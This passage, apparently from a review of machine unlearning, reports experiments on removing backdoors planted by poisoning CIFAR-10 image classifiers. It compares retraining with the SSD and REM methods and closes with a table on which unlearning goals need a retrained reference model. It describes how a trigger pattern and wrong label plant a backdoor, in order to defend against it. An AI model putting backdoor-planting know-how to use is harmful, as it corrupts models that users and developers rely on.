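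Goel and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. They added a small white pattern to the corner of 500 images, or 1% of the training set, and gave them all the same wrong label. A model trained on the data learns to give that label to any image with the pattern. Retraining without the identified images brought no improvement until the developer had found at least 80% of the poisoned images. At that point 100 poisoned images remain, or 0.2% of the training set. They found similar results when they poisoned only 0.2% from the start.

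SSD, the weight-shrinking method, was the only method that worked, and it did much better than retraining. It largely removed the backdoor even when the developer had found only 50 of the 500 images. The usual measure would count this as a large error because it compares the SSD model with the wrong reference, a model that was retrained without those 50 images and still has the backdoor.

SSD reduced accuracy on ordinary images by about 9 percentage points and failed completely in a second test, in which Goel and colleagues swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs. They suggest that the backdoor depends on a few weights, which SSD can find and shrink, while the confusion between cats and dogs is spread over many. The weights' importance scores support this. For the backdoor, some weights were up to about 800 times as important for the forget set as for the retain set. For the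 swapped labels, the ratio stayed below 200.

Retraining did better in the test with cats and dogs, improving steadily as the developer found more of the wrong labels. Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, attribute the difference to how regular the bad data are. If someone mislabels images at random, each undiscovered mistake affects little beyond the image itself. But if all the bad images share a pattern and a label, a few undiscovered ones are enough to teach the model to give that label to every image with the pattern. Retraining when some bad data remain undiscovered is therefore more dangerous the more systematic the poison is, and deliberate attacks are usually systematic.

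Schoepf and colleagues designed their own method, REM, to work even when some bad data remains in the retain set. It adds new neurons to the network, steers the influence of the bad data into them while training on the retain set, and then switches them off. This is similar to the reserved weights in SGTM, except that REM adds its neurons after the original training. They tested REM on random wrong labels, swapped classes and backdoors, with 10% to 100% of the bad data identified. It was the only method that performed well in all these conditions, though the tests covered only image classifiers.

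REM was judged by whether the model then labelled the affected images correctly and kept its accuracy on the others. This is a different goal from forgetting. If some cat images were mislabelled, a reference model retrained without them has fewer cats to learn from. A developer who finds those images and corrects their labels could train a better model than the reference, because it would learn from all the cats.

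Goel and colleagues conclude that retraining is no longer the gold standard when the developer doesn't know all the bad data. A developer with a complete list has to match the result of retraining while using less compute. If the list is incomplete, the developer also has to infer from the known examples what the unknown ones have in common, and more compute can't replace the missing information. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) makes the same point and adds that the task gets harder as α falls.

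This is consistent with Yoon and colleagues' definition, which correctly describes deletion but applies only to the examples on the list. A method can unlearn those 50 images exactly and still leave the backdoor working, so the developer doesn't get the repair they wanted.

### Which goals need a reference

The table applies these arguments to five goals. "Necessary" means that a model can't meet the goal without matching the reference, and "sufficient" means that any model that matches the reference meets the goal.

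| Goal | Is matching necessary? | Is matching sufficient? | Which reference applies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Privacy deletion:** remove the influence of a person's data | Yes, if the duty to delete covers trained models, which is still under debate | Yes for the deletion, but not if the model must also reveal nothing about the person | A model retrained without the person's listed records, with several seeds |
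| **Copyright:** avoid infringing copies | No, unless a court or an agreement requires removal of the work's influence | No, because the reference may still produce something too similar | A model retrained without the work and all known copies of it |
| **Hazardous capability:** keep the model from giving dangerous help | No, because low capability under strong attacks is enough | Only if the reference itself is safe under those attacks | A filtered model, used to separate leftover knowledge from new learning and to estimate the loss of safe knowledge |
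| **Poison removal:** stop the harm that bad data cause | No, because a repaired model may differ from the reference or be better | Yes if the reference saw none of the bad data, but not if the developer removed only the examples they found | A model trained without any of the bad data, which is usually available only in experiments |
| **Non-disclosure:** keep the system from revealing certain content | No, because a filter or refusals may be enough if users can't get at the weights | No, because the reference may know the content from other sources | None for a closed system; for published weights, a retrained model helps to show what is left to recover |
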